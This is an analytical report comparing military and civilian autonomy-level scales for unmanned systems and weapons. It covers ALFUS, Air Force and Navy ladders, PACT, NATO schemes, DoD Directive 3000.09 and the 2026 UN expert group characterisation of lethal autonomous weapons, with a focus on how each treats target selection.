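The working group considered several ideas that could have helped. NIST's record of a 2004 workshop lists as an open question whether to account for how critical a particular human action is, which is what the 30-second approval calls for. The manual mentions the Sheridan–Verplank levels as a candidate metric that needed further investigation. The companion glossary, Huang (2008), *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, notes a proposal to split semi-autonomous operation into "by permission" and "by exception", which roughly match a person in the loop and on the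 loop. Huang thought these categories could be very useful for describing how human interaction affects autonomy levels, but left them in an appendix of ongoing discussions and unresolved issues.

### What the working group left open

Much of the manual lists work still to be done. Several of the environmental metrics have no scale. The operator's mental workload is rated low, medium or high, but nobody had defined those levels. Huang and colleagues ask whether to measure it by the number of screens an operator has to handle, the mouse clicks a task needs, or the share of time the operator can look away. Two raters who chose different measures could easily rate the same crew differently.

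Huang and colleagues accept that the levels may not be evenly spaced and that the differences between them may involve some subjectivity. They also mention a suggestion to use a logarithmic scale. A finished ALFUS level is therefore ordinal at best. Some of its inputs, such as the share of time, are ratio measurements, but they lose that property when a user averages them with ordered categories.

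A level can also change during a mission. A robot might drive itself along an open road but need constant help in a village. ALFUS levels are usually nominal, meaning that they characterise the system in general. The group had not decided how the nominal level should relate to the momentary level, which is the system's level at a given point in the mission. The patrol drone's nominal level would reflect mostly flying and searching, but the level relevant to human control is the momentary one during the attack.

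Comparisons between programmes are doubtful too. Participants asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot. On a universal scale, both might score at the top for human independence but differ on the other axes. If ratings are instead relative to a type of machine or mission, the same number can mean different things. A large ground vehicle can cross ditches that stop a small one but may be too wide for a narrow bridge, and the manual has no rule for deciding which is more capable. Huang and colleagues conclude that comparisons of overall capability between programmes "might or might not be feasible".

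Programmes may also define their own levels, which makes comparison harder. The manual offers two possible sets, one with eight levels and the other with eleven, both running from remote control to full autonomy. Counting from the bottom, the fifth level in the shorter set is "shared", where the person and the machine contribute about equally. The fifth in the longer set is "advanced human guided", one level below "shared". A table that listed a system from each as "level 5" would wrongly imply that they were equally autonomous.

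The group generally considered a single index combining the three axes too simple. Huang and colleagues give three hypothetical systems whose scores for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence are 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. Each set adds up to 15, even though the second system depends on people much less than the first.

An appendix nevertheless explores, as a hypothesis, compressing most of each axis to a score from 0 to 3 and using the sum as the autonomy level. A machine under continuous remote control on a complex mission in a difficult environment would score 3, 3 and 0, which makes it level 6. A simple device doing an easy job in an easy environment with hardly any human involvement would score 0, 0 and 3, which makes it level 3. The remotely controlled machine would therefore count as twice as autonomous as the simple device. The seventh workshop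 had already concluded that remote control belongs at the lowest level, however hard the mission or the environment.

Participants at that workshop also asked whether every member of a level 10 team must be at level 10, and whether a team becomes less autonomous if it includes a person who takes instructions from a machine. By 2007 the group was unsure whether a system's level should be a weighted average over all the missions it performs. Huang and colleagues point out that this might require breaking down every mission in every environment, which would take enormous effort. Rating a whole force would mean repeating that work for many systems.

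### Missiles are out and unattended munitions are in

ALFUS covers unmanned systems, which the manual defines as powered physical systems that have no human operator aboard the principal components and act on the physical world to achieve assigned tasks. They can be mobile or stationary. Examples include unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines, unattended ground sensors, and unattended munitions. The definition excludes missiles, rockets, their submunitions, and artillery.

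This leaves out a large share of the weapons that already find their own way to a target. ALFUS does not rate the fighter pilot's attack with a homing missile, because the fighter has a person aboard and the definition excludes the missile. It does rate an armed drone, so if a fighter and a drone hit identical targets with identical missiles, only the drone's missile would be part of a system that ALFUS rates.

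The 2008 glossary changed the wording slightly, to say that missiles, rockets and artillery are not "considered the principal components" of unmanned systems. This seems to allow a missile to be a supporting component of an armed drone. But Huang does not explain how the missile's own guidance should then affect the drone's score, so the rater would have to decide whether the missile's seeker adds to the drone's independence or falls outside the rating.

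The glossary doesn't define unattended munitions, but according to its notes, the word "powered" is there to exclude passive mechanisms. A simple pressure mine would therefore probably fall outside the framework, while a munition with powered sensors that waits for a vehicle would fall inside. Loitering munitions are harder to place because they search like a drone but end their flight like a missile. Raters have to score one if they classify it as an unmanned aircraft, but leave it out if they classify it as a missile.

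The glossary has a category that might suit orchestration software, which assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. It defines a "logical" unmanned system as software that works independently or commands and coordinates physical machines. Huang's example is a control program on a factory floor, but the definition would also fit a program that directs drones. A rater could at least use the category to record autonomy that no single drone has.

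### Two kinds of aircraft on the three axes

*Platform Autonomy* (Besser and Göge, 2015), an article published by NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), placed two classes of military aircraft on the three axes of the ALFUS model. The first was medium-altitude long-endurance drones, which mostly do surveillance but can carry missiles or bombs. The second was a hypersonic strike vehicle, which was then still at the technology demonstration stage.

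They judged the drone's mission to be complex in every respect. Its environment can be complex too, mainly because it flies slowly, at around Mach 0.3, and within reach of many air defences. They rated its autonomy "on the lower side", since operators direct it from a ground station. The strike vehicle would have a simpler mission, much like a cruise missile's. Flying at hypersonic speed is very demanding, but air defences should threaten the vehicle less. They expected its autonomy to be on the higher side, with a smart autopilot controlling it.

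The comparison is qualitative and uses no metric scores, so it is weak evidence of whether the ALFUS procedure works. It does show how easily navigation can dominate a rating, since the strike vehicle ranks above the drone because nobody needs to steer it. Besser and Göge describe the strike vehicle as a hypersonic cruise missile, a kind of weapon that the ALFUS definition excludes. They also write that today's cruise missiles are automated rather than autonomous, because people identify the target and decide to destroy it before launch. The strike vehicle and the drone could be level on target selection, with a person making the choice in both cases.

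### What became of ALFUS

The applications presented at the seventh workshop all concerned planning and design, and none rated a weapon in service. The contractors tried their spreadsheet on the Future Combat Systems navigation system by breaking down the task of driving. David Knichel, who worked on Army requirements, used the three axes for a team of decontamination robots. He found that they worked for his project and compared the result to a thumbnail sketch that helps people discuss what they need. An Air Force team had begun to apply the metrics to unmanned aircraft operating around a busy airfield.

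The ALFUS terms came into wider use than the scoring method. According to Huang, ASTM International standards for search-and-rescue robots, unmanned aircraft and undersea vehicles adopted or cited the terms to a significant extent, and a Pentagon safety guide for unmanned systems also referred to them. In January 2008 the working group joined the engineering society SAE as a committee on performance measures. In 2009 the Army cancelled Future Combat Systems, the programme for which the group had first written its levels.

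SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025) is the current version of the glossary. SAE has given it "stabilized" status, which means it no longer goes through periodic review. The scoring procedure never became a comparable standard test. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching resource, describes ALFUS as a model for combining several test metrics into an autonomy level, rather than a specific test or metric. NIST still has a web page for the project, *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* (2010), but as of its last revision in May 2026, the page contained little beyond a notice that NIST no longer updates it.

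## Scales made by armed forces and NATO

The ALFUS working group wanted one framework for every agency, but individual services already had their own scales and went on making more. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a book from NATO's Allied Command Transformation, explain that a key purpose of these scales was to help defence leaders and designers track technology programmes and check whether they had met their goals for increasing autonomy. The scales are close to what a survey of weapons needs, because their makers wanted to use them to track a trend. But the trend was in whatever the developers were trying to improve, often how well an aircraft flew and worked with other aircraft.

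### The Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels

Around 2000 the US Air Force Research Laboratory was designing control systems for single drones and for swarms. Bruce Clough, who worked at the laboratory, wrote in *UAV autonomous control system reliability* (2000) that the goal was to make the person a strategist who tells the drones what is needed and leaves them to work out how to do it. His *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2002) described the human's progression from pilot to operator to supervisor. He published a scale for this progression, the Autonomous Control Levels, in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). It runs from 0 to 10.

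At level 0 a person flies the vehicle remotely. At level 1 the vehicle carries out a pre-planned mission, and at level 2 the mission can change. Levels 3 and 4 concern how well the vehicle copes with faults and unexpected events. From level 5 onwards the scale mostly describes groups of vehicles, which coordinate in real time at level 5 and cooperate at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 add a growing understanding of the battle and are called "battlespace knowledge", "battlespace cognizance" and "battlespace swarm cognizance". Level 10 is "fully autonomous".

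The Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, does not fit sensibly at any level of this scale. It flies a pre-planned mission alone, which puts it at level 1 or slightly higher. But it also picks its own target, and in Clough's full chart target choice first appears at level 8, together with inferring the enemy's tactics and planning as a group. Two careful raters could therefore easily place the Harpy seven levels apart.

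The lower rating would also put the Harpy below some weapons that give people much more control. Two armed drones that coordinate their routes in real time but wait for an operator to approve every shot would be at level 5. A laboratory that builds flight controls has good reason to rank the drones higher, since coordination is a hard technical problem, but a scale of how much target selection is left to the weapon should rank the Harpy higher.

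Higher levels can add dangers as well as abilities. Williams and Scharre give the example of level 7, where a vehicle has predictions about the battle within a limited range. If those predictions are wrong about where friendly and enemy forces will be, the vehicle could attack its own side.

The Pentagon's 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft used a version of this scale with "fully autonomous swarms" at the top, and plotted existing and planned aircraft on it by year. A chart like that treats the levels as evenly spaced. Its line could also climb for twenty years as aircraft got better at replanning and teamwork, even if none of them gained the authority to choose a target.

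### Six levels for the Navy and four for the Pentagon

The US Office of Naval Research used a shorter scale that describes the relationship between person and machine more directly. The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems had a four-level scale with very similar names for its levels.

| Navy level | What the system does | In the 2011 roadmap? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | Acts only on a person's input, though it may display information | Yes |
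| 2. Human assisted | Works alongside a person's input but cannot act without it, like anti-skid brakes | No |
| 3. Human delegated | Performs limited control tasks, such as automatic flight control, that a person switches on and off | Yes |
| 4. Human supervised | Performs many activities under a person's top-level permission or direction, and starts nothing outside its current tasks | Yes |
| 5. Mixed initiative | Starts activities in response to its sensors, as the person also can | No |
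| 6. Fully autonomous | Needs no human intervention for anything it was designed to do, in any environment it was designed for | Yes |

Level 4 is awkward for weapons. An air-defence crew might permit its gun to fire at one particular object, which keeps the crew in the loop. Or the crew might permit the gun to fire at anything that enters a certain area in the next hour, and watch in case it has to intervene, which puts the crew on the loop. Both are arguably top-level permission, so both guns would be "human supervised", and the scale would not distinguish being in the loop from being on it, which is the change that most of the public argument is about.

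Whether a weapon reaches Level 6, the top of the scale, depends on what its designers intended it to do, so a weapon meant to do less reaches it more easily. Read literally, the definition counts a landmine as fully autonomous, but not a sophisticated drone that does nearly everything alone and was designed to request help in bad weather.

The two top levels also differ, despite sharing a name. In the 2011 roadmap, people give a fully autonomous system goals, which it turns into tasks and performs on its own, but a person can still change the goals or step in during an emergency. A weapon could therefore be fully autonomous in that sense and still have someone on the loop. The Navy's wording neither requires nor rules out such a person.

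Planners sometimes assumed that autonomy would rise with the complexity of the environment and the mission. INCOSE's *UAST Roadmap*, a plan for testing unmanned and autonomous systems, pairs "teamed semi-autonomy" with a moderate environment and a moderately complex mission. It pairs the next stage, "collaborative autonomy", with a complex environment and a complex mission. That may be a sensible order for building test ranges, but a weapon can choose its own targets in an easy environment on a very simple mission.

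### The British scheme for pilots

British researchers studied how a computer could help fast-jet pilots who were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. An earlier idea was a "safety net" that would temporarily take control from the pilot, but it was hard to persuade pilots to accept it. In 2002, *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, presented an alternative from the Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project. Under this scheme, called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), the pilot agrees in advance to a set of "contracts" that specify what the computer may do.

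| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Commanded | Nothing | Performs the task |
| 1. At call | Gives advice if the pilot asks | Keeps full authority |
| 2. Advisory | Gives advice | Decides whether to accept it |
| 3. In support | Gives advice, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
| 4. Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can revoke the action |
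| 5. Automatic | Performs the task | Can interrupt |

The middle levels are named after British Army terms for kinds of support, so that military users would find them familiar. The scale is clearly related to the Sheridan–Verplank levels but omits most of their distinctions about what the computer reports after acting. The shift from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop falls clearly between levels 3 and 4. The pilot can interrupt the system even at the highest level.

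PACT rates each task separately, so an aircraft has as many ratings as it has tasks. Taylor and colleagues give the example of releasing chaff, the material that aircraft scatter to confuse enemy radar. This task is at level 5 by default. Under certain circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level can drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The task's rating is therefore a rule that gives different levels at different times. An inspector could find out the rule, because the system stores the details of each contract.

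The pilot's condition can change the level too. The project's software used brain activity, heart rate, gaze and other signs to estimate how well the pilot was coping. For a pilot who knows they are disoriented but can't overcome it, Taylor and colleagues proposed running flight recovery, collision avoidance, mission replanning and defensive systems all at level 4. This would raise mission replanning from level 2. A rating for the whole aircraft would have to average over tasks, pilots and states of health, and such an average would have no obvious use.

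PACT is the best of the military scales for recording who has authority over one task at one moment. Its designers made it for a pilot inside the aircraft, and the tasks in their examples are mostly defensive, but its wording also allows a rater to use it for target selection or engagement. However, a PACT level describes authorisation and configuration, so a foreign analyst with a captured drone and no access to its operator's settings could seldom establish it.

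*Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, a 2005 US report, describes a prototype station for controlling several drones, with separate autonomy levels for allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. Route planning is part of navigation, imagery analysis contributes to target selection, and weapon control is close to engagement. These separate levels are much closer to a profile of a weapon than a single number is, but the researchers built the station to test ways of changing the levels during operations, not to rate drones in service.

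### NATO's attempts

The NATO Industrial Advisory Group, through which defence companies advise the alliance, produced a four-level scheme in 2004. It was part of an early study of how much autonomy industry thought it could achieve safely. Williams and Scharre give the levels:

1. Remotely controlled system: what the system does depends on the operator's input.
2. Automated system: its behaviour depends on fixed, pre-programmed functions.
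3. Autonomous non-learning system: it pursues goals by means of fixed functions or a fixed set of rules.
4. Autonomous learning system: it can modify its rules to improve how it pursues goals, within overarching rules that it cannot change.

The study group judged that nearly all drones of the time were at level 1 or 2. It also held that autonomy changes how a person interacts with the system but does not remove the person from the loop.

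Only the step from level 1 to level 2 of this scale concerns independence from people, while the later steps concern the software. Levels 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart by observation, since both allow "fixed built-in functionality" and differ in whether the behaviour is directed at a goal. The Harpy follows fixed rules in pursuit of a goal, so it could be at either level. Level 4 raises a problem that was less pressing in 2004. Engineers can train target-recognition software on a large set of images and then freeze it before installing it in a drone. Although the software has learned, the drone does not change its own rules in service, so it belongs no higher than level 3. A force could therefore let such drones select all their targets without having any system at level 4, the top of the scale.

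In the same NATO book, Andrew Williams argues that the level of human control matters, and that the difference between automatic and autonomous is almost irrelevant to how much human control is appropriate. If he is right, as he seems to be about weapons, three of the industrial group's four levels classify systems by the wrong criterion.

Williams had reached a similar view in an earlier NATO-led project, which ran in 2013–14 and included Austria, Finland and Switzerland as well as NATO members. The resulting guidance in *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014) contains no scale of autonomy levels. Kuptel and Williams note that people had tried to describe such levels and to separate "autonomous" from "automatic", without reaching a consensus. They would have preferred people to stop using the term "autonomous system", but thought it was too late. They compare it to calling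 a vehicle "radio-enabled", which might have made sense when radios were new but is useless now that nearly every military vehicle has one.

The guidance recommends describing particular functions, such as navigation and fuel management, as autonomous, and concentrating on how much control people have and what type of decision they have handed over. This is good advice for anyone building a profile, but it comes without grades, so users would have to supply their own. The recommendations do not necessarily represent the policy of any country that took part.

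In 2016, NATO still had no definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Future Unmanned System Technologies*, a study from the alliance's air power centre, Haider and Catarrasi (2016) found that NATO's official glossary mentioned "autonomous munitions" in its entry for a device that delays arming, but did not define them. They proposed a set of tiers as a common baseline for settling what autonomy is, where it begins and how it differs from automation.

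Haider and Catarrasi describe a common understanding within NATO that lethal weapons should not have autonomous capabilities. They also describe guns already in service, such as Skyshield on land and Phalanx at sea, with a mode that, once someone activates it, lets them fire within seconds of detecting a target. They regard these guns as close to the limit. Without an agreed boundary, nobody can tell whether such a gun is within the limit.

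Even "semi-autonomous" has had a loose meaning. Besser and Göge, writing for the same centre in 2015, apply it to large drones that follow commands such as a change of course or an order to destroy a target, while the operator makes the decisions. Their definition covers how an operator steers the aircraft as much as how anyone chooses a target. A drone could therefore change from semi-autonomous to remotely controlled just because the operator started steering it with a joystick.

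NATO does not appear to have an agreed autonomy scale today, and its more recent work has moved towards human control. The trade outlet GovConExec reports that a study from NATO's Science and Technology Organization on "meaningful human control" of military AI sets out methods for ensuring suitable oversight. These methods have a different aim from grading machines, so NATO could agree on them without agreeing on how many levels of autonomy there are.

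### A NATO scale that measures something else

NATO does have an agreed set of numbered levels for drones, and people can easily mistake it for an autonomy scale. It belongs to STANAG 4586, a standard that lets one country's control station work with another country's drone. The five levels of interoperability describe what a given station can do with a given drone:

1. Receive the drone's sensor data indirectly, through someone else.
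2. Receive the data directly from the drone.
3. Also control the sensors or other payload.
4. Also control the aircraft in flight, but not its launch or recovery.
5. Control everything, including launch and recovery.

The level describes the connection between a drone and a station. A drone that a pilot flies by hand from take-off to landing can operate with a station at level 5, and so can one that flies itself and needs only an occasional instruction. If an allied station can only watch the video from either drone, the level for that station is 1 or 2, although the drone is as autonomous as before.

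These levels would often rank systems in the wrong order if used to measure autonomy. Level 5 gives the people at the station the most control, but they have almost no control over a munition that accepts no instructions after launch, which is one reason to consider that munition highly autonomous. Unlike most autonomy scales, the standard separates control of the payload from control of the aircraft.

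### The Defense Science Board's objections

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the best-known criticism of autonomy levels, recommends that the Pentagon abandon them altogether. The task force that produced it had reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of levels. Its often-repeated complaint is that the services, and even groups within a service, wasted time and money on competing definitions that they then had to reconcile.

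The task force thought the services had misunderstood Sheridan. He had provided terms for describing how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given time. Military planners had turned these into a development plan, with each level a harder milestone than the last. They built functions to reach the next level, whether or not these helped the operator complete the mission. According to the task force, this led to brittle designs that worked well in expected conditions but needed extra people when something unexpected happened.

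It also objected that a system can be at several levels at once. One function may need a person while the computer handles others, and this division of work can change during a mission.

The task force proposed examining three aspects of a design instead of assigning it a level. The first is who benefits from the autonomy, which could be the operator of one vehicle, the leader of a team or the commander of the whole mission. The second is when the autonomy applies, since the opportunities to use it differ between starting a mission, carrying it out and ending it. The third is what the designers give up in exchange. The task force listed five trade-offs, including one between performing optimally in familiar situations and adapting to surprises.

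Its example of the last trade-off was drone patrols. Planners had expected to keep about 20 going for reconnaissance and similar work, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. Although the aircraft had no crew aboard and a fair amount of automation, it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol.

The complaint about brittle designs is serious for engineers, but it doesn't show that a survey can't rate existing weapons. The point about several levels at once is an argument against giving a weapon a single number, but a survey could still rate each function separately at a stated point in the mission. PACT worked roughly that way ten years earlier.

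The proposed framework could not replace levels as a measure, and the task force offered it only as a candidate and a starting point for better design. Two analysts who applied it to the same drone would each describe who uses the autonomy, when, and with what trade-offs. Neither would produce a grade, so their work could not be used to tell whether one force had gone further toward autonomy than another.

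The task force also stated that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. This was a reasonable reply to commanders who imagined computers running out of control, but it uses "supervise" very broadly. By that standard, a Harpy's crew supervises it merely by deciding when and where to launch it. A measure of weapons has to distinguish that kind of supervision from the approval of each attack, and even a crude scale can do so if it puts the two at different levels.

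### Why ladders came back

Autonomy COI (2015), a briefing by the Pentagon's autonomy research community, repeated the recommendation to embrace the new framework. But a U.S. Air Force vision document still uses levels. Under its plans, many functions would have "varying levels of autonomy", from fully manual through advice on decisions to a person supervising on the loop. Control of a task would also pass back and forth between the airman and the machine, which fits the task force's criticism.

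The Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, argued in *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) that the Air Force needed a new framework combining types of unmanned aircraft with levels of autonomy. It pointed out that the Pentagon's drone categories did not address autonomy and that ALFUS was not specific to aircraft. Its framework separated the core functions that keep an aircraft flying from its mission functions. Good navigation would then not raise the rating for mission functions, though target selection and engagement would presumably still be grouped together as mission functions.

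The institute's definition of autonomy is more problematic because it requires a system to direct itself adaptively, which the institute takes to imply some machine learning. A weapon that picks its targets by fixed rules would then have no autonomy, however little control its operators had.

Autonomy scales persist mainly because they are convenient. Williams and Scharre note that simple scales give policymakers a reasonable understanding of the subject and fit easily into policy and regulations, though they are too ambiguous for engineering. An official can promise level 4 by a certain year much more easily than a better balance between efficiency and thoroughness. Dropping the levels had not produced agreement on what "autonomy" means, either. CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US military, still described it as a term without a universal meaning.

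*From Remote Control to Collaborative Swarm Intelligence* is a manufacturer's scale from Palladyne AI, which sells software for drones. The firm complains that dozens of companies use "autonomous swarm" for anything from basic collision avoidance to full collaboration. It offers levels for drones and swarms based on those for self-driving cars, which it praises for defining autonomy by who is responsible for perceiving, deciding and acting, and not by how impressive a feature looks. That principle is sound, but a company that sells swarm software has an obvious interest in where the boundaries between levels fall.

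Commercial UAV News' *What Does True Aerial Autonomy Look Like* describes another commercial scale, this one for flying. Its levels 4 and 5 are very similar, differing mainly in the range of environments in which the drone can fly. To reach level 5, a drone has to fly successfully and repeatedly in any environment without help from a pilot. That ability is valuable in a war such as the one in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. A drone can reach level 5 whether or not a person picked its target before the link went down.

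The top levels of these ladders have so little in common that "fully autonomous" or "level 5" means almost nothing without the name of the scale:

| Scale | What the top level means | Separate ratings by function? | Does the machine select targets at the top? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, level 10 | The vehicle understands the whole battle and needs little guidance | No | Yes |
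| Office of Naval Research, level 6 | The system needs no help with anything it was designed to do | No | Only if it was designed to |
| Pentagon roadmap of 2011, level 4 | The system turns people's goals into tasks, and people can still step in | No | Not necessarily |
| PACT, level 5 | The computer performs one task, and the pilot can interrupt | Yes, by task | Only if that is the task |
| NATO Industrial Advisory Group, level 4 | The system modifies its own rules within fixed limits | No | Not necessarily |
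| STANAG 4586, level 5 (interoperability) | The control station can do everything, including launch and recovery | Partly, since it separates payload from flight | The level gives no information about this |
| Commercial scale for aerial autonomy, level 5 | The drone flies in any environment without help | No, it covers only flight | The level gives no information about this |

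## Official definitions based on who selects the target

Government rules for autonomous weapons mostly classify them by who selects the target instead of using autonomy level scales. The main American definition is in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and the main international one is in a report that a United Nations expert group adopted in September 2026. Each definition depends on a question with only a few possible answers, so both should be easier to apply than ALFUS, which uses weights and averages.

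### Two American categories and a subset

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it and defines three terms:

- **Semi-autonomous weapon system:** once activated, the Pentagon intends it to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
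- **Autonomous weapon system:** once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system:** an autonomous weapon system whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, so the three categories are not successive levels. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself is autonomous whether or not a sailor is watching and could switch it off. The directive's main boundary is therefore between a person in the loop and a person on the loop, which the Navy's "human supervised" level blurred.

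A semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. Only the choice of target has to stay with the operator. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or specific group "for engagement", so software that only identifies an object as a tank has not selected a target. The operator also has to be a person, as Sari (2026) points out in a working paper on target selection, so a missile is not semi-autonomous if a program picks the target and passes it to the missile.

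The definitions overlap. An autonomous weapon "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that the Pentagon intends to engage only targets selected by an operator. A drone meets both definitions if it can select its own targets but the Pentagon intends it to wait for approval. Just Security's reading of "can" as able and authorised would make that drone semi-autonomous. The directive's review rules partly support this reading, since they exempt a semi-autonomous weapon from review only if it has no mode in which the Pentagon intends it to act autonomously.

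Intention is closest to authorisation, because commanders need specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that would require senior review. It is still distinct from authorisation, as it is from capability, configuration and use.

### What depends on the category

The directive bans none of the three kinds of weapon, and a weapon's category mainly determines who has to approve it. For most autonomous weapons, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree again before the weapon enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against attack, as long as their targets are objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military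 need.

A programme manager who classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous avoids two rounds of senior review, so the label warrants some caution. Under the directive, the Pentagon's purchasing rules must require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt. Together with the approvals, those records would be close to an official census of new American weapons by category, but the directive does not require anyone to publish them.

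According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though it notes that the Pentagon has not said so directly. That reading is hard to draw from the text, which describes an approval process but does not indicate whether any weapon has been through it.

Weapons in all three categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described this standard in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Since the same standard applies to every category, a rater can't use it to choose between them.

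### A tank formation that scatters

"Specific target group" is the hardest term to apply. The directive defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Neither a general class of target nor a specific type, such as one model of tank, counts. An operator who sends a munition to attack "that column of tanks" has therefore selected the targets, but if the order is to attack "any tank of that model", the munition selects them.

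Just Security describes a case between the two. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks.

If the group consists of those particular vehicles, the operator's selection still holds wherever they go, but the drones have to recognise them. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so by the time the drones take off, each tank could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which may also contain other tanks. If the software can recognise only the model, it will attack whichever tanks of that model it finds, and a model is not a specific target group.

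If the group was the formation, it stopped existing when the tanks separated, and the drones are now choosing their own targets. The brigade could restrict the drones to an area, but that only reduces the number of tanks they can choose from. The directive's definition of a group does not mention area.

A nearby passage on homing missiles suggests a way to decide. Missiles that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures to maximise the probability that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. A swarm that arrived 30 seconds after the sighting might pass this test, because a tank at the same speed would have moved only 250 metres. A swarm that took off 20 minutes after the sighting probably would not. The same drones with the same orders could therefore be semi-autonomous in one attack and autonomous in another. However,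 "maximise" sets no minimum probability, so two raters who agreed that a swarm had a 70% chance of hitting only the selected tanks could still classify it differently.

Drones would avoid the problem if they reported that the column had gone, then waited for new instructions. Similarly, the directive says that any weapon it covers must stop or get more input from the operator if it cannot complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. But this rule governs how a weapon should behave, and a weapon that breaks it does not automatically change category. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon specify how tightly bounded a group must be.

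### The order to revise the directive

In a memorandum dated 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. In August, *DoW Issuances*, the Pentagon's official list of its directives, still showed the January 2023 version. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so raters still have to use the 2023 definitions.

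A new version of the 2023 text might not change its definitions much. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points to a lack of specific protocols for testing AI. The 2023 text calls for rigorous tests of weapons that use AI, but only in general terms. The Pentagon could rewrite its rules on testing and approval without changing the definition of "specific target group."

The "debacle" in Freedberg's title was a public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over whether the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model Claude in "fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz and Kahn write in their CFR article that the dispute was partly about how that term, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei defined it, differs from the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon systems". The directive has no "fully autonomous" category. A promise to keep a model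 out of fully autonomous weapons could cover only weapons that nobody can stop, or also a ship's defensive gun with a sailor watching it.

Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that large language models would add much to such weapons at present, because software aboard a weapon has to do a narrow, well-defined job.

### The United Nations characterisation

The expert group in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS, works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed.

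Under paragraph 25 of the report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target without any action by its human operator, "in a way that results in loss of life". The main sentence of the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had no condition about loss of life.

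Before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, he said that it applies to a system based on what the system can do, regardless of the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them.

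He added that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement. A weapon therefore seems to need only the ability to kill. A munition designed to destroy radars would meet that condition if the attack could kill the radar's crew.

The chair also explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase in one of the sub-paragraphs, means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they set only a category or class and the system decides which objects within it to attack, as the Harpy does, the system still falls within the characterisation.

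This is close to the American boundary, and the tank formation raises the same problem here. The chair's example of a specific group was a formation that personnel had identified, and he did not address one that breaks up. The two texts differ slightly over who may select the target. If a brigade's planners pick the column and the drone crew only launches the drones, people planning the attack have determined the group, as the chair's explanation requires. But the directive refers to an operator, which it defines as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so a rater who reads it literally could object that no operator selected the target.

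#### Agreement on the text and disagreement about its use

The chair called paragraph 25 a working characterisation. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph is descriptive and that the report creates no new legal obligations. According to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said at a preparatory meeting the following week that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted the text to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The Associated Press reported that the treaty's review conference in November extended the talks for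 two years without binding commitments.

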